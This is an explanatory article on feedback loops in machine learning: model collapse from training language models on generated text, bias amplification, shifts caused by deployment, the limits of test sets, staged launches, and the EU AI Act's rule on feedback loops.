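A typical chain of models keeps less variance than this average. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. A few chains whose variance grows pull up the average, while half of all chains end with less than about 13% of their original variance.

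Rare items are the most likely to disappear. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and each model learns only from 1,000 pages written by the previous model, which reproduces word frequencies exactly. The word has a 37% chance of being absent from the next training set, and if it is absent, no later model can recover it. A larger dataset protects this word but not the rarest ones, because anything that occurs only once in a large training set has the same 37% chance of being absent from the next set of the same size.

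### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the first widely read result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They describe an early stage of collapse, in which models lose the rare cases, and a late stage, in which the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They also prove that the bell curve's variance goes to zero with probability 1 even if each model uses the unbiased estimate, which divides by 99 instead of 100. With that estimate, the expected variance stays constant, but after 100 generations half of all chains have a variance below about 36% of it.

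Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens in the training set and had it generate the next 64, which produced a new dataset of the same size for training the next model.

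Over nine generations trained without any original data, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. It worsened only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

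Some of this may come from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, whereas the bell-curve example draws points at random. To check whether repetition caused the damage, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled. Repetition alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test still used beam search, so it doesn't rule out an effect from the search method.

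### Adding new data to the old

In both the bell-curve example and the main language experiment, each generation's data replace the data before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that text on the internet accumulates instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. When new stories replaced the old, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When they accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" data here were already synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.)

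The bell curve shows why. Suppose the spread is fixed and each model estimates only the mean. If the current estimate is A, the next 100 points have an average of A + e, where e is sampling error. A model that uses only the new points moves to A + e. A model that uses all i batches so far moves to

((i − 1)A + A + e)/i = A + e/i.

The error in batch i therefore shrinks by a factor of i, and its contribution to the expected squared error shrinks by i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the error after the first fit to real data:

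| Data for each new model | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest 100 points | 10 | 100 | none |
| Only the latest model's points, but 100 more each time | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| 100 points, of which 10 are new real ones | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All points so far | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same π²/6 limit for linear regression. The limit doesn't require real data to keep a fixed share of the total, since only 1% of the accumulated data are real by generation 100. In the TinyStories experiment, models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic collections still got worse, though more slowly, so the quantity of data alone doesn't prevent the decline.

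Accumulating data doesn't necessarily preserve variety. When the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, the version trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, and its error kept rising slowly. Developers must also be able to train on all the accumulated data. If they train each model on a fixed-size sample of it, the error seems to level off in experiments, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

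### What counts as collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on model collapse and identifies eight definitions of the term. Some define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, which could mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Others define it by changes in the model's output, such as lost variety, missing rare cases or invented content. One defines it as extra training data becoming less useful.

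The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

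Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Shumailov and colleagues switch between definitions of collapse. In the bell-curve theorem, the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit because of the mean, not the shrinking variance. The mean's expected squared error grows by 1% of the original variance every generation. In almost every chain, however, the mean stops moving once the variance has gone, and the average error grows only because of increasingly rare chains in which the variance became huge. Since a developer can afford to train only one chain, this is a good reason to define collapse by what happens in a single chain, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) does.

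Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the critique doesn't come from a neutral party. According to the critique, average error will not grow without limit, but models will lose some rare content, and nobody knows how much. It also includes a calculation that, with as much text as the internet holds, trillions of generations could pass before anyone noticed the onset of total collapse. That calculation applies to the whole distribution, so a dialect word that appears on one page could still be lost much sooner.

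The dispute continued after that paper. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says the field still has no general definition of collapse and cites work in which larger models and datasets made it worse.

### When a model amplifies a bias in its data

Models trained on earlier models' outputs can keep their average error low while exaggerating a pattern in the data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto imagine a program that tags photos of women in hospitals, where two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the photos don't show which are which. The most accurate program tags every woman as a nurse. If users post photos with these tags and the developer collects them, the next dataset contains too many nurses. A program that tagged a random two-thirds as nurses would be wrong more often but would keep the proportion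 in the data the same.

Suppose people add m new examples in each round and the model adds k. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. If the data settle with a bias of g, the people's share has no bias and the model's share has at most g + δ, so

g = k(g + δ)/(m + k), which gives g = kδ/m.

The model's own bias is then at most g + δ, or

δ(m + k)/m.

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, its bias can grow to five times δ. At 50%, it can only double.

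Taori and Hashimoto tested this on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy improved by 1.6% because it had more data. Gender labels were far less stable. In photos of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women, so δ was 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as women, or 95% when people labelled half of the new photos. For activities where most people were men, the share labelled as women fell.

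They also had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete sentences for 13 rounds. When it picked words at random from the more probable ones, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the repetitive text about jackrabbits. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data reduced the final beam search average to 0.8, but made the model much worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599.

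### Chains of models that lose minority groups

Wyllie and colleagues trained each image generator on the previous generator's images, and each classifier on new synthetic images that the previous classifier had labelled. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the classifiers predicted which faces people had marked as attractive. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the smaller gender group's share of the generated faces fell to zero.

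Results differed on other datasets. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour stood in for a social group, the generated pictures came to look like the digit 8, or like all the digits on top of one another, but the balance between colours hardly changed. On coloured house numbers, the majority group with the favourable label came to make up 60% of the pictures. The researchers conclude that it is hard to predict which group will become dominant. With CelebA, some of the damage came before any feedback, because the first generator misrepresented the original photos so badly that a classifier trained on its pictures did little better than chance.

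When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against labels from the one before it, accuracy was nearly 100% and measured unfairness was close to zero. This was because each classifier had learned its predecessor's mistakes, and the test counted them as correct. The decline appeared only when they scored the classifiers against the original, human-labelled data.

Mixing in 50% real data slowed the decline considerably. Filling each training batch as evenly as possible with every combination of group and label made classifiers fairer on the digits and on CelebA. It did not do so on a dataset of faces from seven racial groups, because the first generator had produced too few usable pictures of six of those groups.

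*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* found widening disparities in text using a similar chain, in which a model with half a billion parameters continued the openings of real biographies and was then trained on the results. All of these models are much smaller than current commercial ones.

### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a model had written or edited. The share is growing faster than before.

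The estimate corrects for mistakes by the detector, which matters most when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Before language models were in common use, it would have flagged about 5% of pages when the true share was close to zero. If it now flags 25%, the true share is

(0.25 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 23.5%.

The figure counts pages that someone polished with a model the same as pages that a model wrote, and it describes the web rather than any laboratory's training data. If a quarter of a developer's new examples came from its own model, the limit on bias in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem would be 1.33δ, compared with 5δ if 80% did.

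Developers can filter out machine-written pages. Removing every page flagged by the detector above would reduce the machine-written share from 23.5% to about 3%, but it would also remove 5% of the human-written pages. If those pages were mostly by people with an unusual style, the filter would remove some of the variety it was meant to protect. Marking machine-written text when it is generated avoids this problem, and Taori and Hashimoto report that Google watermarked its machine translations so that its translation model would not learn from them. But a watermark helps only those who can detect it, so Shumailov and colleagues call on developers to share information about where text comes from.

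Schaeffer and colleagues expect laboratories to cope with machine-written text in their training data, because they believe that filtering is improving and that leading laboratories already have copies of the web from before such text became common. Training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The claims about filtering and older copies of the web are based on the researchers' understanding of how laboratories work rather than on measurements.

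Laboratories also deliberately train models on synthetic text, such as a stronger model's solutions to maths problems. If the source is sound, this is safer than collecting whatever text is online. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in its theory, a model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse if that other model's own data come from stable sources.

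Filters and watermarks can't remove a model's influence on what people write themselves. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that machine-made phrasing can persist in a community after people and institutions select it, and then enter later training data. This could change how people write even if nobody retrained a model. Writers who fear that a detector will flag them also have a reason to change their style, much as loan applicants change the features a lender scores. Taori and Hashimoto's bound assumes that the m human examples in each round keep coming from the original distribution. If people start writing more like the models, those examples carry some of the models' bias too, and the bound no longer applies.

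## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a test set can still show

In all nine cases, a deployed rule changes the data that its developer would use to judge or retrain it. The table lists the cases by section heading. A loop "reinforces" a prediction if deployment makes the prediction look more correct in later data, and "cancels" it if deployment makes it look less correct.

| Case | What the rule changes | Effect on its predictions | What retraining does | Remedy that fits | Evidence |
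|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driving program trained on a human driver's data | Positions the vehicle reaches | Neither; errors lead to more errors | Helps if an expert labels the new positions | Collect data where the program goes | Real van, video games |
| Poverty scores that applicants learn to change | Recorded answers | Cancels | Can start another round of gaming | Anticipate the response | Real programme, field experiment |
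| A lender that retrains its credit model on applicants who adapt | Features and repayment | Either | Settles if the response is weak | Limit sensitivity; compare nearby rules | Simulations |
| Loan approvals and the later credit scores of two groups | Later credit scores | Either | Learns from scores that earlier loans changed | Measure what loans do to borrowers | Simulations on real scores |
| Police patrols sent where crime was recorded before | Which crimes enter the records | Reinforces | Preserves or widens the imbalance | Reweight records; explore | Simulations; a field trial that did not test the loop |
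| Risk scores that trigger help, in hospitals and schools | Outcomes, through treatment | Cancels if help works; can reinforce if doctors withhold care | Can remove a useful warning | Predict risk without treatment; hold out patients | Simulations, one real school system |
| Recommender systems that change what their users choose | Clicks, follows, sometimes opinions | Mostly reinforces | Can lock in the current ranking | Randomise; compare with a baseline | Field experiments, simulations |
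| Several providers learning from the same people | Who uses which provider | Mostly reinforces | Can specialise, cycle or become chaotic | Test providers together | Mostly simulations, one audit |
| Language models trained on text from earlier models | Later training text | Reinforces common patterns | Loses rare content if new text replaces old | Keep old data; add human data | Experiments with small models |

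Reinforcing loops are harder to notice than cancelling ones. A developer who tracks only accuracy after launch may trust patrol software because records from the patrols it directs seem to confirm its predictions. The same developer may withdraw an effective hospital warning system because its warnings look wrong when treatment prevents the predicted harm.

Old data are also more useful in some cases than in others. An expert driver's action for a given position stays correct, and old human text preserves rare words. A hospital's records from before the score show what happens when doctors don't act on it. But poverty surveys from before the programme come from families with no reason to lie, so a rule that fits those surveys well may be easy to game.

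Keeping a rule secret can help only if people change their data on purpose. Secrecy doesn't protect crime records, which patrols distort even if no resident has heard of the software. Random patrols can find crimes that officers would otherwise have missed, but a hospital may have recorded every outcome and still not know which ones its treatment changed.

### The guarantee that fails

A test set supports a precise statement about future errors. Suppose a developer scores a finished classifier on n independent cases that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than s is at most 2e^(−2ns²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

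s = √(ln 40 / (2n)),

which is about 0.014 for 10,000 cases. If the measured error is 5%, the true error is between 3.6% and 6.4% at 95% confidence.

This holds for any classifier and any distribution, but only for the distribution that the test cases came from. Call that distribution D, and the one after deployment D(θ). The total variation distance between them, TV, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving a case can at worst turn a correct decision into a mistake, or the reverse, so

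|error after deployment − measured error| ≤ √(ln 40 / (2n)) + TV(D, D(θ)).

If deployment moves up to 10% of the probability mass, the error measured on the test set and the error after deployment can differ by up to 11.4 percentage points, 10 from the shift and 1.4 from sampling. A classifier with a measured error of 5% could therefore be wrong 16.4% of the time. A test set of a million cases would reduce the sampling term to 0.14 points but would not reduce the 10 points from the shift.

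The simplified poverty programme reaches this limit. If it covers 10,000 families, the 800 that move below the cutoff of 50 account for 8% of the probability, and the error rises from 0 to 8%.

The test set contains no information about how large TV will be. The sensitivity ε in the lender's convergence theorem doesn't bound it either, because ε limits the *average distance* that cases move. If 30% of families score 51 and each lowers its score by two points, the average move over all families is only 0.6 points, but 30% of the probability has crossed the cutoff.

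A static test set still measures how a rule performs under the conditions in which the developer collected the data. This measurement is enough to catch ordinary overfitting and can help separate learning from steering. But it can rank two rules in the wrong order, as it did with the poverty cutoffs of 50 and 42.

### Accuracy among people who respond

In *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) ask how much of a classifier's accuracy carries over to people who react to it. In their example, a loan applicant has $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The classifier penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay down debt. This improves the applicant's score but leaves their net worth unchanged.

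For a classifier h, their upper bound on the error after deployment is

error after ≤ error before + λ + Δ.

Here λ is the lowest total error any one available classifier can have on the old and new populations combined. Δ is the largest change between the two populations in how often two available classifiers disagree. This bound can be much tighter than the one with TV, because changes that no available classifier can detect don't affect Δ. If applicants dye their hair and no classifier uses hair colour, Δ stays at zero. But if the relation between features and outcomes changes, there may be no single classifier that does well on both populations, in which case λ will be large.

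The bound has the same form as an older one for shifts with outside causes. In practice, a developer facing an outside shift can often collect some data from the new population before deploying a classifier, but when the classifier itself causes the shift, that population doesn't exist until the developer deploys the classifier.

Chen and colleagues also prove that some errors are unavoidable. For a yes/no outcome,

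larger of the two errors ≥ ½(change in the share qualified − change in the share accepted),

where both changes count as positive. Suppose deployment raises the share of qualified people by 20 percentage points, but the share that the classifier accepts by only 10. The two shares can't match both before and after, so the classifier must be wrong about at least 5% of people on one of the two occasions.

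Suppose one classifier is best on the old data and another is best after deployment. In a simple model of strategic response, the first has at most √(2Be/3) more error after deployment than the second, where B is the furthest anyone can move on a scale from 0 to 1 and e is the second classifier's error on the old data. With B = 0.15 and e = 10%, the limit is 10 percentage points. Cutting B to a quarter would halve the limit.

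This model assumes that someone who reaches a higher score is as qualified as people who already had it. It therefore describes a student who studies, but not a phone owner who sends extra texts to raise their score. Chen and colleagues concede that a decision-maker generally can't calculate the paper's bounds before deployment without a model of how people will respond.

### If the developer knows the form of the shift

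Sometimes a developer can describe the response in advance, at least roughly. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) ask whether learning from old data alone is then possible. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that with enough cases, a learning method will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one available.

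They mainly study a response in which the prediction changes the probability of the outcome along a straight line:

new probability = a × old probability + b.

The numbers a and b take one pair of values after a positive prediction and another after a negative one.

Suppose a navigation app predicts heavy traffic on 40% of roads, and 80% of these would be busy if nobody saw the forecast. Of the other roads, 10% would be busy. On old data, the app is wrong 14% of the time. Now suppose a forecast of heavy traffic halves the chance that a road is busy (a = 0.5, b = 0), while a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers and raises a 10% chance to 28% (a = 0.8, b = 0.2). Forecasts of heavy traffic are now wrong 60% of the time and the others 28%, so the overall error is

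0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 40.8%.

The calculation uses only old data and four numbers. The developer can repeat it for every candidate rule and choose the one with the lowest result. Kirev and colleagues prove that any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable under this kind of response.

The four numbers are hard to get. Suppose the developer knows only a range for each, and the widths of the ranges add up to w. Then for any learning method, there are situations in which, with probability at least one half, the rule it learns is at least w/4 worse than the best one. If each range is 0.05 wide, this lower bound is 5 percentage points, and more data from before deployment can't reduce it.

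The paper extends the result to responses that change features too, under stronger conditions. No case that was impossible before may become possible, and none may become more than M times as common. The shift must also depend on the rule only through its decisions. The paper's second version added this last condition after a reviewer found a mistake in the proof. The bound on sampling error grows in proportion to M, so it becomes very loose when many applicants cluster at a cutoff.

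In simulations with credit and income records, the method was more accurate than ordinary training once the response was strong. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% because it learned to predict outcomes that its own predictions would cause. A lender could also reach 100% by causing every default it forecasts.

### Confidence intervals for a retrained rule

An institution that retrains may want to know how precisely its data determine the new rule. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for how estimation errors in one round affect the next round's sample. If a lender fits slightly wrong parameters to one sample and deploys them, it draws its next sample from a slightly different population.

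Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how this error carries over. For a rule with one parameter, let g be the change in the next fitted rule for each unit of change in the current one, and let v be the variance that each new sample adds. Then

next variance = g² × current variance + v.

If g and v stay the same, the variance levels off at v/(1 − g²). In the loan example, g is 0.2, so inherited error adds about 4% to the variance. With g = 0.8, the variance would be 2.8 times v. An interval based only on the latest sample's error would then contain its target about 76% of the time, instead of the 95% the lender intended.

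Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, a later paper with the same main title, simulated a loan market in which higher interest rates drive away the safest borrowers. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 2,000 new cases in each round. With mild feedback, ignoring the inherited error made almost no difference, but an interval around the first fit often missed the stable rule because the lender had not yet retrained enough to reach it. With stronger feedback, ignoring the inherited error also made the intervals too narrow.

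An interval for the stable rule must therefore account for how far the current rule may still be from it. If g is at most 0.8 and the lender's initial rule was within one unit of the stable rule, the lender's rule could still be 0.11 units away after ten rounds of retraining.

To estimate g, the institution has to try out slightly different rules, as in the search for the optimal rule. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Their method needs one extra version of the rule per parameter in each round, which may be reasonable for a tax rate but is impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters. The theory also requires the conditions of the lender's convergence theorem, including a sufficiently weak response. Even then, the interval shows only where the stable rule lies, not whether that rule is accurate or good for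 borrowers.

### Learning from recorded predictions

The institution's own log of past predictions and outcomes is evidence that is easier to obtain. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such data can show how a different prediction would have changed the outcome.

Records collected under an old model are often not enough to predict how a new model would change outcomes. Suppose an applicant's chance of default is cx + kŷ, where x is debt as a share of income, ŷ is the predicted risk, and c and k are unknown. If the old model always predicted ŷ = x, we can estimate only the sum c + k from the records. If the sum is 0.6, applicants with x = 50% default 30% of the time, whether the predictions have no effect (c = 0.6, k = 0) or a large one (c = 0.2, k = 0.4). A new model that predicts 20% for these applicants would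 leave their default rate at 30% in the first case and reduce it to 18% in the second.

The researchers prove that this problem is general when the old model always gives the same prediction for the same features. They identify three ways around it:

- **Random variation.** Similar applicants receive different predictions, so the lender can compare their outcomes. This tells the lender about a new model only if the old one sometimes made the predictions that the new one would make.
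- **A complicated old model.** If the direct effect of debt is a straight line but the old predictions curve, a matching curve in the default rate reveals the effect of the predictions.
- **A few fixed labels.** A jump in outcomes where the label changes shows the label's effect, as in the evaluation of dropout warnings in Wisconsin.

The second and third ways assume that the direct effect and the prediction's effect add up. If they don't, a jump at the cutoff is evidence only about people near it. All three assume that predictions don't change who applies or what their features are, and that each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction. Traffic forecasts violate the last assumption, because a driver's journey depends on the forecasts other drivers receive.

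Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that lenders may also be unable to assign interest rates at random. Without one of the three ways, adding the old predictions to a model as an extra input can make it worse, and in their simulations it reduced accuracy under a new rule. They advise using such models for small updates, since estimates further from the old predictions depend more on assumptions.

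Logs are even harder to interpret when each action changes the conditions for later ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, by Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, describes a robot that earns 8 points a day for doing its task at a walk and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors. If each run lowers all later rewards by 5%, running still earns more than walking on any given day, but from day 11 onwards a robot that always runs has a lower total than one that always walks.

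In records from a robot that mostly ran, the reward for walking would fall too, although walking does no damage. Extending that trend would underestimate how well a robot that only walked would perform. Chandak and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the records twice, once for the actions that earned the rewards and once for the actions that changed the motors. The log must contain every action the new policy might take, along with its probability. They also assume that the way performance changes stays the same over time, which is doubtful for a population that learns new tricks.

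### Telling a caused shift from an outside one

Ordinary drift detectors can show that a company's incoming email has changed, but not whether the spam filter caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment called CheckerBoard. It divides cases into groups by the value of one feature and gives each group an arbitrary prediction instead of the model's. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions.

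If senders respond to the filter, a kind of message should become rarer while the filter blocks it and more common once the filter lets it through. There is no reason to expect changes caused by Christmas advertising to follow this pattern. A statistical test then compares the observed changes with the two predictions.

In simulations of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback more reliably when the predictions stayed in place longer. When the periods were short and the feedback was weak, it usually missed it. With no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider these results promising, but 20% is high for a test with a 1% significance threshold, so an alarm is a reason to investigate rather than proof of feedback.

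The method also requires that the classifier's operator be allowed to make arbitrary decisions. An email provider could do this for a few messages, but a court couldn't use a checkerboard pattern to decide which defendants to release. Applying the pattern to only some cases reduces the harm but makes feedback harder to detect.

How a developer should respond to a shift depends on its cause. Frequent retraining can keep up with slow outside changes, but if the classifier's own decision rule causes the shift, frequent retraining may only speed up the cycle of shift and retraining.

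### Staged and randomised launches

A pilot can restore the test-set guarantee for the new distribution. Suppose a company applies a new rule to a random 5% of its users. If users don't affect one another's responses and have finished responding, the pilot cases are draws from D(θ). With 10,000 independent cases, the measured error is again within 1.4 percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence.

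People don't always respond to a pilot as they would to a full launch. Suppose a spam filter would cost a sender $1,000 in sales if it covered every inbox, and changing tactics costs $100. A pilot on 5% of inboxes costs the sender only $50, so the sender does nothing and the filter does well. The sender adapts once the filter covers everyone. A short pilot can also miss people who respond late, and it doesn't recover outcomes that the classifier's decisions leave unrecorded.

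A staged launch, which extends the rule to more people in steps, reduces the first risk. If only the people who receive the rule respond, a step that adds 5% of users can shift at most 5% of the probability in the data distribution, so the overall error can rise by at most 5 percentage points before the company checks again. Each step needs a random comparison group to separate the rule's effect from outside changes. The holdout groups in "Risk scores that trigger help, in hospitals and schools" serve this purpose, and the exploration in "Police patrols sent where crime was recorded before" also recovers missing outcomes.

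### What a safety or fairness test certifies

For rare harms, even a small shift in requests can push the rate far above the limit estimated from a test set. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 independent test requests. At 95% confidence, the true rate of dangerous answers to similar requests is at most about 0.03%. If users discover which wordings get dangerous answers and 1% of requests move to those wordings, the rate could reach 1.03%, about 34 times that limit.

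A claim about every possible input avoids this problem. If a bank's software blocks any loan above $10,000, it will do so no matter who applies. But testing a sample of cases can't establish such a claim, and the claim covers only what the software does, not what happens to the borrowers afterwards.

Developers can also report how much the data can shift before a claim might fail. Suppose a regulator allows an error of 8%, and a classifier's measured error is 5% on 10,000 cases. Subtracting 1.4 points for sampling error leaves 1.6 points. The claim is safe if deployment moves at most 1.6% of the probability, and the developer then has to give evidence that the shift will stay within that limit.

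A fairness claim requires this calculation for each group. If 500 of the 10,000 test cases come from a minority group, the sampling error for that group is about 6 percentage points. A limit on the overall shift also does little to limit the change in the group's error. Suppose deployment changes every case in the group and none outside it. Only 5% of the total probability has moved, so the overall error can change by at most 5 points, but the group's error could go from 0 to 100%.

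The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, states more broadly that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once deployed. Feedback from deployment is only one reason for this gap. A test can also be too narrow or contain questions that a model saw in training. Better test questions can fix both problems without evidence of how users respond.

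Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

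The wording fits patrol software that learns from the crimes its own patrols discover, but it fits some of the other cases less well. A poverty score that never changes doesn't "continue to learn", even if every applicant adapts to it. The hospital's warning also causes problems without a biased output, because retraining can remove a correct warning.
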